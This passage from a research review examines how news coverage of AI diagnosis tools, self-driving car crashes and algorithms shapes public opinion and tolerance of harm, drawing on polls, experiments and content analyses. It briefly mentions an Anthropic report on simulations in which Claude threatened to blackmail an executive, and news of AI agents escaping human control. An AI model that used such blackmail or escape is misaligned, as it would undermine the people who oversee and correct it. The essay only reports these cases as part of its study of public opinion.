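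The reported size of the advantage also varied. The Indian news site Ummid published *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), a figure that fits only the comparison with physicians who had no reference materials (83 / 22 ≈ 3.8). The ratio is about 2.3 against physicians who had them, and about 1.7 for the emergency cases. In the South Korean outlet iNews24, a subheading in Park's *"Better Than Doctors"* (2026) applied a ratio of 3.7 to emergencies too, although the article gives the correct figure further down. Park also calls the test a "clinical validation", which suggests that it involved real patients.

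Some outlets were more careful. Fox News put the main limitation in its headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), and added that the results needed closer examination. EconoTimes reported that no specialist teams took part and that the scores do not show whether patients would fare better.

Only a content analysis can measure how favourable coverage of AI is overall, but these few reports do fit the critics' complaint about sources. Lapid, Syzov, Park and EconoTimes all describe the study in some detail, yet none quotes a doctor or researcher from outside Microsoft. They also leave out what went wrong in the other 17% of the complex cases, about 52 of the 304. Missing a cancer and misnaming a harmless rash would each count as one error, so a reader deciding how many errors to accept would want to know how serious these errors were.

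Some of the exaggeration starts before reporters get involved. When Microsoft first published results for MAI-DxO, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, wrote that its success rate on "real-world case records" was more than four times that of experienced physicians. Three days later, Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025), in Fortune, repeated "four times" and called the records "real-world medical cases" in a photo caption. The press release for a different *Science* study claimed that an AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study but called that claim "too optimistic". The researchers had tested whether the model could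 suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not whether it could manage a patient in real time.

Microsoft also supplied the talk of unstoppable progress. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that everyone in the world wants this technology and that the company would do all it could to speed up its arrival. All of these headlines name Microsoft, but Lapid, Park and EconoTimes do not mention OpenAI, although the results came mostly from its model. Companies want to be named when the news is good, so stories about harm are a better place to look for coverage that leaves them out.

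### An experiment on human-like wording

Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it and whom they blame. Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wanted participants with no background in computer science or AI. They collected 900 responses and excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815.

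Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Two groups read about large language models, and two read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The articles were neutral explainers, and the researchers made a human-like and a neutral version of each. They changed verbs that suggest human abilities and sentences in which the AI acts by itself. For example, the human-like version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Some edits made companies the actors in the neutral version, so that companies use recommendation systems to influence what people buy, rather than the systems influencing it themselves.

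A fifth group, with 97 people after exclusions, read unedited articles that warned of danger. One was a paper on catastrophic AI risks. Another was a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google and warning about the technology. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. This group served as a check, because if even these articles changed nobody's mind in one sitting, a finding that wording had no effect would mean little.

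Participants answered questions before and after reading. They considered six harms beforehand and six different ones afterwards, and for each they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a wrong answer about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. Other questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. The effect of wording is the average change among readers of the human-like version minus the average change among readers of the neutral version.

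Hou and colleagues weighed the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the answers are five times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The average ranks of the user, the developer and the AI moved by no more than about 0.11 on the scale from 1 to 3 in any of the five groups.

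The evidence is weaker for each technology alone. For language models, seven measures favoured no effect, and the one about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect. The rankings of users and of the AI itself were inconclusive. The ranking of the developer favoured no effect for both technologies, which counts against the idea that human-like wording makes readers overlook the company.

People who read the warnings had a more negative view of AI's impact on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). But the evidence favoured no change in how responsible they held users or developers (with Bayes factors of 4.8 and 3.3 in favour of no change).

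These before-and-after results are less reliable than the comparison of wordings, because the researchers did not compare the warned group with people who had read something else. The questions about safety testing differed before and after, and every participant got them in the same order, so some of the lost confidence could come from the questions themselves. The harm rankings have the same problem. The question about society was identical both times, so its result is the most convincing of these.

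Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that wording matters. Its effect could build up with repeated exposure, or could be too small for a study of 815 people to detect but still matter across a whole population. Participants' previous exposure is another problem, one that Druckman and Leeper warned about in such experiments generally. About 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot. Most had probably read many times that AI "thinks" or "decides", and reading eight pages of neutral prose may not undo the effect of that.

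The ranking question also makes it hard to tell whether readers overlook companies, because it lists the developer as one of three possible culprits, a reminder that newspaper readers don't get. An open question, such as "Who, if anyone, should have to answer for this?", would show whether readers think of the company unprompted.

### Missing facts and inevitability

Hou and colleagues changed the wording of their explainers but kept the substance the same. Their result for wording therefore doesn't address the main problem with the coverage of Microsoft's study, which was that it left out facts such as the use of simulated patients and the absence of specialists. The researchers suggest that readers respond more to what a text tells them than to its style, which makes missing facts more worrying. But the texts that influenced people were warnings. The experiment didn't include a success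 story with its limitations removed or ask participants how much harm they would accept.

A direct test would give one group the Microsoft story as Lapid wrote it, and another group a version that also explains the simulations and the missing specialists. Both groups would then read about a hospital where the software missed a cancer. Researchers could ask how many such errors readers would accept before the hospital should stop using the software, and who should have to explain the error. Some readers would probably blame the doctor who relied on the software, even if the doctor had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". If readers are lenient toward the company, praise in the news may not be the reason. People tend to feel less moral anger when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which is known as the algorithmic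 outrage deficit.

The least certain part of this view is the claim that believing AI is inevitable makes people more tolerant of harm, since the belief could also make them less tolerant. Someone who expects AI in every hospital may accept its errors, or may demand strict rules because patients won't be able to avoid it. Big promises could also backfire, as Reynolds argued about robotaxis. A reader who believed that Microsoft's software outperforms doctors might be lenient about small errors but unusually angry about the first serious one.

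## The view that news changes opinion little

Sceptics think news stories rarely change minds, so they doubt both the argument that coverage makes people too strict about AI and the argument that it makes them too lenient. They think people judge AI by their values, their own use of it and its effect on their lives, and that news coverage mostly follows or confirms what people already think. On this view, a copywriter who has lost clients to chatbots will resent AI whatever she reads about it, and a student who passed chemistry with a chatbot's help will dismiss much of the bad press.

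If the sceptics are right, opinion should stay fairly steady when the news changes, and people AI affects differently should disagree even when they read the same stories. This is hard to test because most of the evidence is observational. Researchers recorded what people thought, and sometimes what they read, but did not assign them stories to read.

### Polls since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure rose to 52% in 2023, and later surveys found 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Sceptics can point out that the figure changed by no more than two points during three years of robotaxi crashes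 and record test scores.

The total stayed steady, but concern moved sharply in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A sceptic of news effects would attribute the rise among the young to AI threatening people starting their careers most, and the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs did rise from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But nobody can yet observe the next 20 years of the job market, so some of that expectation may come from the news. The two age groups probably also get different news.

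Other polls show larger shifts in opinion. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% and then 47%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

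Over roughly the same year, the negative share rose by 11 points in one poll, 8 in another and 2 in the third. Wording affects the level even more than the trend. Quinnipiac's "more harm" figure in March was 16 points above Gallup's in May. In Quinnipiac's poll 34% expected more good, compared with 9% in Gallup's, where 52% chose the middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. That conclusion is well supported, but whether opinion has been stable depends on which poll question one trusts.

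Several polls in September 2026 followed a burst of news about AI agents escaping human control, and comparing two of them with earlier polls favours the view that news changes opinion little. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 53% expected more harm than good from AI, which the pollsters call "little changed" since March. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September thought AI was developing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in February, although its question offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it.

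Two other September polls fit this view less well. Three-quarters of Americans told CNN that AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). A single poll cannot show that opinion has changed, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) claims a change in its title. YouGov recruits respondents from a panel that anyone can join, a method Roser considers too unreliable to include.

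These questions measure concern, expected harm and views on the pace of development, but not tolerance for harm. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about a trade-off in September, when 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These respondents would accept delay for safety but could still disagree widely about how many injuries or wrongful decisions are too many.

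### More users, but no less concern

AI use grew over the same period. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. A change in the question may explain part of the increase, but the share using ChatGPT also rose each year, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. If using AI made people comfortable with it, negative answers should have become less common.

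People's own use of AI does not seem to determine what they think of it as a whole. In the February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it, but 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Their more pessimistic view of society must come from something other than their own chatbot use, and news is an obvious candidate, along with films, friends and employers.

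The timing of the changes is also hard for the sceptics to explain. Concern in the Pew series rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when only 18% of adults had tried ChatGPT. For ChatGPT use alone to explain the rise, nearly four in five of those users would have had to become more concerned than excited. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting harm rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, but the share who said AI affected their day-to-day lives "a lot" was 21% both times.

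These figures weaken the claim that personal experience drives opinion, but they do not show that news does. Between 2023 and 2026, the systems also improved, employers adopted them and politicians began to argue about them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. There is no comparison group of Americans who lived through the same years without the news. Without alarming stories, concern might have risen less, or just as much because of job losses. Unchanged opinion is equally ambiguous, since favourable and unfavourable stories could each have had a large effect and cancelled out.

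Opinion also creates news. McClain and Park mention that young adults' scepticism about AI has made headlines, and each of these polls led to articles about how worried Americans are.

### Tweets before and after fatal crashes

A fatal crash makes the timing easier to study because researchers can compare the days just before and after it. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) compares tweets from the 15 days before and after two fatal crashes in March 2018, the Uber crash in Arizona and one involving a Tesla on Autopilot. The researchers collected more than 1.7 million tweets using five keywords and classified their tone with software.

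The negative share of tweets about self-driving technology rose from 14% to 46% in a month. Tweets about Uber changed less, with the negative share rising from 19% to 30% and the positive share falling from 27% to 23%. At first sight, the 32-point rise is strong evidence against the view that news changes opinion little.

But tweets can become more negative without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that before the crashes there were 100 tweets about self-driving cars, 14 of them negative. If the same 100 tweets appeared afterwards, along with 59 negative ones from people who had never liked the idea but had no reason to mention it before, the negative share would rise to 46% (73 of 159). A tweet that only reports that a self-driving car has killed a woman may also count as negative because of the word "killed", whatever its author thinks of the technology. News outlets tweet their own headlines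 too, so some of the tweets counted as reaction to news coverage may be part of that coverage.

In the motoring-association polls mentioned earlier, fear of riding in a self-driving car rose by 10 points, about a third of the 32-point rise in negative tweets. The polls and the tweets measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to assume that public opinion shifted as much as the tweets did.

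A window of 15 days also cannot show whether the anger lasted. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment* (Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues, 2024) covered a much longer period, with six million tweets about self-driving cars from 2012 to 2021. Over the decade, 41% were negative, 33% positive and 27% neutral. An algorithm that finds the date at which a series changes most divided the decade into a positive period up to May 2016 and a negative one from June 2016 until the data end in December 2021. The researchers attribute the start of the negative period to a fatal Tesla crash, and argue that the Uber death reinforced it and the mainstream media amplified it.

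This is better evidence that the mood changed for good, at least on Twitter, but weaker evidence about the cause. A negative period can include months of recovery followed by new shocks. The people tweeting about self-driving cars in 2021 were also not necessarily those who had done so in 2012, when the subject may have attracted mostly enthusiasts. With six million tweets, even a tiny difference between the periods would be statistically significant, so the test the researchers report is weak evidence of how large the change was. Like the motoring-association polls, the timeline cannot show how people would have reacted to the same crashes with less coverage.

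### Following the news and living with the technology

Surveying the same people twice avoids mistaking a change in who responds for a change in opinion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times, they asked how strongly people supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it. They reversed the scores for the last question and averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 4. They then tested which habits and characteristics in March predicted a person's score in the autumn, after controlling for their March score.

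News use did predict change. Among people who started with the same score and were otherwise similar, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than those who followed it less than a few times a month. This difference is a little under 0.3 standard deviations and somewhat larger than the 0.22-point gap between men and women in the same analysis. Relying on technology in daily life did not predict any change distinguishable from chance.

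The apparent advantage of news over experience rests on a weak test of experience. Respondents rated their reliance on technology from 0 to 3 and averaged 2.66, so most were near the top and their answers varied little. The question also covered every kind of technology and was asked more than two years before ChatGPT was released. A similar survey now could ask about using a chatbot at work, riding in a robotaxi or losing a job to software, and might find a larger effect of experience.

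The result for news has its own weakness because people choose what they follow. Someone who reads about technology every day probably likes it, and might have come to like AI more over those six months even without the news. Controlling for their opinion in March removes only part of this difference. The sceptics can also point out that among people who rarely watched science fiction and rarely talked about technology, following the news predicted almost no change. We would expect this if news mostly strengthens ideas people already have, though these interactions explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion.

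People's first thoughts about AI differed in emphasis from the news coverage. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of news stories about AI from the period presented it as a source of progress and 33% as a danger running out of control. When they asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned a danger of that kind and 9% mentioned progress.

Values matter too. People who deferred more to scientific authority were more supportive in March and became even more supportive by the autumn. Party allegiance also predicted opinion, but the direction has reversed since 2020, when Republicans were more opposed to AI than Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The two parties' supporters seem unlikely to have exchanged basic values in six years. They may instead have learned their leaders'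 positions, such as President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down, which most voters learn about from the news.

A field experiment in 2023 tested the effect of experience with algorithms by assigning that experience at random. Researchers hired American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided whether the worker would get the better-paid of two tasks. Chance actually decided, and the work was the same either way. Workers who believed an algorithm had chosen for them were less satisfied and put in less effort. But when a seemingly unrelated employer surveyed them four to seven days later, they were no more or less willing than the others to let algorithms help decide on parole, food stamps or police patrols. This was true even of those whom the algorithm had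 supposedly turned down for the better job.

The workers' task was to rate short comments by experts, and those randomly given favourable comments about AI became more supportive of its use in government, including many who had been sceptical at first. This is the one study here that randomised both reading and experience, and only reading changed views, the opposite of what sceptics of news effects predict. Still, losing two dollars to an algorithm is mild compared with losing a benefit or a job, and the workers were paid to attend to comments that were not written as news.

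### Separating the news from the event

Most people learn of a crash only from the news, so without coverage they would have nothing to react to. It makes more sense to ask how much the amount and kind of coverage affect their reaction to a given crash.

To test whether news coverage changes how much harm people will accept, researchers could recruit panels in many cities before any robotaxi crash and record what members read and how often they use robotaxis. They could ask members how many injury crashes per million miles they would accept before wanting the cars off the road. They would then need similar crashes that got different amounts of coverage for reasons unrelated to the crashes themselves, such as one on a quiet news day and another on the day a hurricane hit.

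Suppose the average answer starts at 3.0 everywhere. A month later it is 2.9 in cities with no crash, 2.8 where a crash got little coverage and 2.4 where a similar crash got a lot. The drop of 0.1 in cities without a crash is the background trend. A crash with little coverage lowers tolerance by a further 0.1, and heavy coverage lowers it by another 0.4. If both groups of cities with crashes ended at 2.8, the sceptics would have good evidence that extra coverage adds nothing. Repeating the question six months later would show whether any difference lasted.

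Comparing one pair of cities would not be enough, because the cities could differ in other ways and national news would reach both. Researchers could study experience in the same panels by giving randomly chosen members free robotaxi rides. If riders' tolerance then fell less than other people's after a heavily covered crash, experience would be reducing the news's effect on them. The existing polls cannot test this more limited version of the sceptics' claim.

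## What the press says about self-driving cars

Most press articles about self-driving cars are neutral or favourable, and alarm comes in short bursts after serious crashes. Researchers have counted alarming and flattering stories in Germany and across the European Union, and have tracked who and what French journalists write about. People who think news makes the public too strict about harm assume that alarming stories dominate, while those who think it makes the public too lenient assume that flattering ones do.

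### German newspapers

Researchers in Germany analyzed 359 articles about "autonomous driving" that five leading newspapers and news sites published between May 2017 and October 2018. They counted phrases such as "magic technology" as positive and phrases such as "death algorithm" as negative. About 74% of the articles were neutral. At least one benefit appeared in 59% of articles and at least one risk in 35%. When they weren't neutral, headlines were more often negative and full articles more often positive, so people who read only the headlines got a more negative picture.

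This period included the Uber death in Arizona and a fatal Tesla crash five days later. In the 14 days after an accident, the tone of coverage became more negative, especially in headlines, but the balance between arguments for and against the technology did not change.

Schwarz and Faj (2025), in *Public versus individual autonomous mobility*, studied 503 German articles from January 2018 to February 2023, nearly nine in ten of them from regional papers. They coded each article for the parts of Entman's definition of a frame, such as who benefits or suffers, who is responsible and what should be done. A clustering algorithm then sorted the articles into three groups:

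| Main emphasis | All articles | Cars and self-driving in general | Public transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral traffic and business news | 37% | 34% | 42% |
| Benefits | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| Safety and regulatory concerns | 29% | 41% | 8% |

The overall share of articles stressing concerns, 29%, depends heavily on which articles were sampled. Many German towns were testing driverless buses, which had not had a major accident, and local papers mostly welcomed them. Without the articles on public transport, the share would have been 41%. National outlets stressed concerns in 54% of their articles and regional ones in 25%, so their readers could reasonably disagree about whether the German press was alarmed.

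Even among the articles that stressed concerns, only about 19% judged the technology negatively, and most were neutral or balanced. Only about a quarter followed an accident or scandal. Others had general headlines, such as "Robots, ethics and responsibility". The coders agreed only moderately well on whether an article was positive or negative, so these shares are approximate.

### Companies in the French press

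Lesteven and Thébert (2022), in *Who cares about AVs?*, examined 4,852 French articles from 2012 to early May 2018 and 43,363 tweets from the last five months of that period. They used software to sort the texts by theme but did not score tone, so their results show whom and what journalists wrote about.

Journalists wrote mostly about companies. In the last five months, nearly nine in ten articles named an organisation involved with the technology, usually a company such as Google, Tesla or Uber, and much more rarely a public body. Companies were also the main sources of information. How governments should manage the cars was one of the rarest themes. After the carmaker Renault bought a stake in its publisher in December 2017, the magazine *Challenges* had the second most articles in the sample, though this does not prove that Renault influenced its coverage.

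Some of this coverage fits the complaint that journalists present progress as unstoppable. Lesteven and Thébert found many headlines that announced a vehicle for a particular year and rarely used words like "could" or "might". They also traced the spread of a consultancy's forecast, reported by the financial daily *Les Echos* in December 2017, that robotaxis could cut sales of new cars by 32% by 2030. A journalist at the paper tweeted the figure with "could" and got 10 retweets. A few days later an influential commentator tweeted that robotaxis *will* cut sales by 32%, and got 130. Her tweet also mocked people who buy a car and use it for 20 minutes a day, so the change to "will" may not explain the extra retweets.

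### Europe in 2024 and 2025

Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026) searched 581 popular news sites in all 27 EU countries for *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*, a joint report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament. They found 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025, when robotaxis began to spread. An algorithm classed 47.3% of the articles as neutral, 38.2% as positive and 14.4% as negative.

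Coverage peaked on 11 October 2024, with 53 articles, after Elon Musk unveiled Tesla's planned robotaxi, the Cybercab. The four largest topics covered launches, expansion or technical progress, and together made up 16.7% of the articles. Attacks on Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles and the US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot each made up 1.5%. Coverage grew in 2025, and positive and negative articles both became slightly more common relative to neutral ones.

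The algorithm rated tone from headlines alone, after translation into English. If headlines were still more negative than articles, as in the earlier German sample, the full texts were more favourable than these figures suggest. But a positive headline may have nothing to do with safety. One in the sample was about a jump in Tesla's share price after Donald Trump announced simpler rules for self-driving.

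The search may also have missed some crash reports. Its terms, which had to appear in the headline or opening lines, included phrases such as "autonomous vehicle" and "self-driving cars" but not "robotaxi" or "Waymo". A report that began "A Waymo hit a cyclist" would not have counted unless it also used one of the listed phrases near the top.

Damjanovski and colleagues compared how much each country published about self-driving cars, not how favourable the coverage was. Luxembourg's news sites published about 32 articles on the subject per 100,000 and Italy's about 30, compared with 9 to 10 across the EU. Denmark came last with 0.24, which is probably too low because the search terms left out *selvkørende*, the usual Danish word for "self-driving".

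These counts stop a month before a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, and they do not cover American outlets. AllSides' *Self-Driving Cars* (2026), a roundup of coverage from different viewpoints, covers some of the US debate in May 2026, after the flooding incident in San Antonio led Waymo to recall about 3,800 robotaxis. It includes safety worries and arguments over whether driverless cars address "feminist issues" or only benefit a "Big Tech elite". A failure can apparently prompt articles that are mainly about other things, but one roundup is not enough to tell how common they are.

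### Why an average hides the alarm

French coverage of the Uber death shows how a burst of alarm develops. On 19 March 2018, when the news reached France, all the major titles quoted at length from the same report by the news agency AFP. Coverage of self-driving cars, which averaged 17 articles a day over the five months, rose to more than 50 at its peaks. Interest had faded by the third day, but it picked up on 22 March, when US police released a video of the crash, and again on 27 March, after Arizona banned Uber's tests. The later waves did not keep growing. In Germany, Schwarz and Faj found a large spike that same month in articles stressing safety concerns, all of them about cars or self-driving in general rather than buses.

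An average over a year or more can hide such a burst. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles a month about self-driving cars, of which 4 are positive, 5 neutral and 1 negative. In the twelfth month there is a fatal crash, and it publishes 40, of which 4 are positive, 12 neutral and 24 negative. Over the whole year:

- 48 of the 150 articles are positive (32%).
- 67 are neutral (45%).
- 35 are negative (23%).

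The newspaper's coverage was more favourable than unfavourable overall, but 60% of its articles in the month of the crash were negative.

The average also counts every article equally, however many people read it. If each routine article has 1,000 readers and each article in the crash month has 10,000, people would read negative articles 251,000 times and positive ones 84,000 times. That is about three to one, even though the newspaper's average across articles is favourable. None of these content analyses measured readership, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

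Good news can also come in bursts, as it did with the Cybercab. In the French sample, the Uber crash led to 106 press articles and the Consumer Electronics Show, a technology fair in Las Vegas, to only 26. But the fair led to more tweets than the crash, 7,685 compared with 5,998. Many of the tweets about the fair came from people promoting their own products or commenting as experts, so the higher count doesn't simply reflect greater public interest in the fair.

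### Missing facts

Lesteven and Thébert found that the vast majority of French articles did not discuss the overall accident record of self-driving cars, and that those about the Tesla crash seldom mentioned the Uber crash of the same month. The German researchers who coded 359 articles tried to record whether each compared machines with people, but dropped the category because their coders disagreed too often. Their study therefore cannot show how often readers saw this comparison, which much of the safety debate depends on.

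The number of self-driving car crashes in the news is a poor guide to how many happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports, with collisions companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, and California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

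Editors may have chosen well despite that weak correlation, because companies had to report even minor scrapes, which are rarely worth an article. But a reader who counted incidents in the news would have learned almost nothing about whether collisions were becoming more or less common. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat as the cars drove more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

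Many articles also don't explain who is supposed to be watching the road. This matters because a crash on Autopilot raises questions about a human supervisor that a robotaxi crash does not. Of the 359 German articles, 42% gave no indication of how automated the vehicle was. Those that did were not always clear, because the sample used 350 different terms, including "robot" and "self-steering car". In the later German sample, 46% of articles did not give the level of automation. Academics can blur the distinction too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a paper about responsibility for AI harms, describes the 2016 Autopilot crash as the first recorded death involving a self-driving car.

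*What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes?* (King, 2023) analyzes local news reports on 202 fatal Tesla crashes, 155 of them in the United States. Software found three main topics in the reports: how the vehicle moved, the investigation and the casualties. The words that defined those topics included "lane", "highway patrol" and "pronounce dead", but not "Autopilot". A fatal crash in a Tesla is not necessarily a failure of automation, because the driver may have been steering.

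The word "fire" appeared in 30% of King's cases, and King warns that heavy reporting of such details could make Teslas seem less safe. The emphasis on fire may not be an exaggeration, though. In a separate set of 71 Tesla deaths, King's team found reports of fire in 26% of crashes, compared with 3.3% for conventional vehicles. A battery fire is a real danger, but it is little evidence of how well a car drives itself.

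Details missing from news reports can matter to people who use these systems. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reports interviews with owners of partly automated cars. One owner had changed her car's settings after a news report blamed an accident on aggressive settings. The report gave her a reason to worry but not enough technical information to choose the right settings for her own driving. She is only one driver, but her case shows that a reader can take a crash report seriously without knowing how to respond.

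Legal responsibility gets some attention, mostly as a general problem. The five German outlets mentioned the law more often than any other obstacle, but in only 16% of articles. In the days after the Uber crash, some French articles discussed responsibility for accidents. None of these analyses reports how often journalists explained who would have to compensate an injured person.

### How the press reports ordinary crashes

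Robotaxi coverage can look harsh or mild depending on how reporters treat human drivers. In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019) coded 200 US local news articles from February and March 2018, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists. For each sentence about a crash, they recorded whether it mentioned who or what caused the crash, whom it focused on, and whether it referred to a driver or only to a vehicle.

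The articles often left out the driver. About a third of the 416 sentences mentioned neither the driver nor the vehicle, as in "A pedestrian was hit." Of the sentences that mentioned one or the other, 81% referred to the vehicle and 19% to the driver. In 27% of the articles, the driver was never mentioned.

A third of the articles included a detail implying that the victim could have avoided the crash, such as crossing outside a crosswalk. These details may well have been true, but no article gave the distance to the nearest crosswalk. Ralph and colleagues conclude that the coverage shifted blame from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists. The exact shares are uncertain because their coders often disagreed about the sentences with no driver or car and about the details implying that victims were at fault.

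Reporters also treated nearly all of these crashes as isolated events. Only 6% of the articles focused mainly on putting the crash in a wider context, and only 8% gave the number of crashes in the area. None quoted a planner, traffic engineer or other road-safety expert, and nearly all the information came from the police. Ralph and colleagues suggest that young reporters with tight deadlines rely on police reports, and that police avoid blaming drivers they have not charged.

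Some robotaxi headlines state more directly that the vehicle hit someone. Only about 5% of headlines in the ordinary crash reports took the form "A car hit a pedestrian" or "A driver hit a pedestrian". Axios, KQED and Semafor all used that form for the Santa Monica crash, writing that a Waymo or robotaxi hit or struck a child. Unlike "a car", the name "Waymo" also identifies the company. But FOX 4's headline about the death in Dallas, "Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo", followed the more usual pattern. A proper comparison would code headlines the same way for robotaxi crashes and human-driven crashes of similar severity in the same outlets.

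### Implications for the three views

The European figures show that the press does not mostly attack self-driving cars, which rules out the simplest version of the view that news makes people too strict. Defenders of that view can still argue that a few days of alarm matter more than months of routine praise, particularly if readers see the headlines and never learn the crash rate. The American reports on ordinary crashes also support their complaint about a double standard. But if part of that double standard comes from mild reporting on human drivers, editors could correct that part by reporting human crashes more fully, without softening their coverage of robotaxis.

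Critics who think coverage makes people too lenient have good evidence that companies supply much of the information and that benefits get more space than risks. There is less support for their worry that coverage leaves companies out, because French journalists named them constantly. However, these studies did not count how often coverage that named Uber also explained what the company owes a victim's family. Praising a driverless bus for helping disabled people get around is also different from excusing the harm it might do.

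The German press has published neutral and favourable articles about self-driving cars for years, yet Schwarz and Faj cite survey evidence that only 4% of Germans would accept driving errors from these cars comparable to those of human drivers. Sceptics can argue from this that the usual tone of coverage doesn't determine how much harm the public will tolerate. But the 4% would also make sense if the Uber crash had outweighed all those articles.

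## What the press says about algorithms and AI

Most coverage of AI, like most coverage of self-driving cars, is neutral or favourable. Even in North America, where coverage of AI is unusually negative, this is true of about two-thirds of articles. But researchers who count articles about "AI" mostly miss articles about the software that public bodies and employers use to make decisions about people. Anyone in the street can film a car crash, but a defendant whom a computer rates as dangerous may never learn how it produced the rating. Reporting on such software therefore often depends on a journalist who gets hold of the records and does the statistics.

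### North American caution

Before chatbots became popular, researchers mostly found that press coverage was enthusiastic. Studies from 2019 and 2020 found that the press wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation, and a 2020 count by Brewer and colleagues had a similar result. These findings gave critics of hype good reason to worry, although studies of automation coverage more broadly found that journalists focused on companies when they wrote about responsibility. Coverage grew more negative after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

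Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. Of the 12,924 articles in the study, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 served as a comparison. They had matched the search without being about AI, some only because they mentioned Air India.

Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize the moral of each article in a sentence and then reduce it to a few keywords. They counted an article about AI as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list that included "risk", "fairness" and "accountability". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from the other three regions.

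North American articles about AI were also more negative, with a 33.1% chance of a negative rating compared with 13–15% elsewhere. But the chance was even higher for the North American comparison articles, at 40.8%. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects a general habit of North American journalism, not a special worry about AI.

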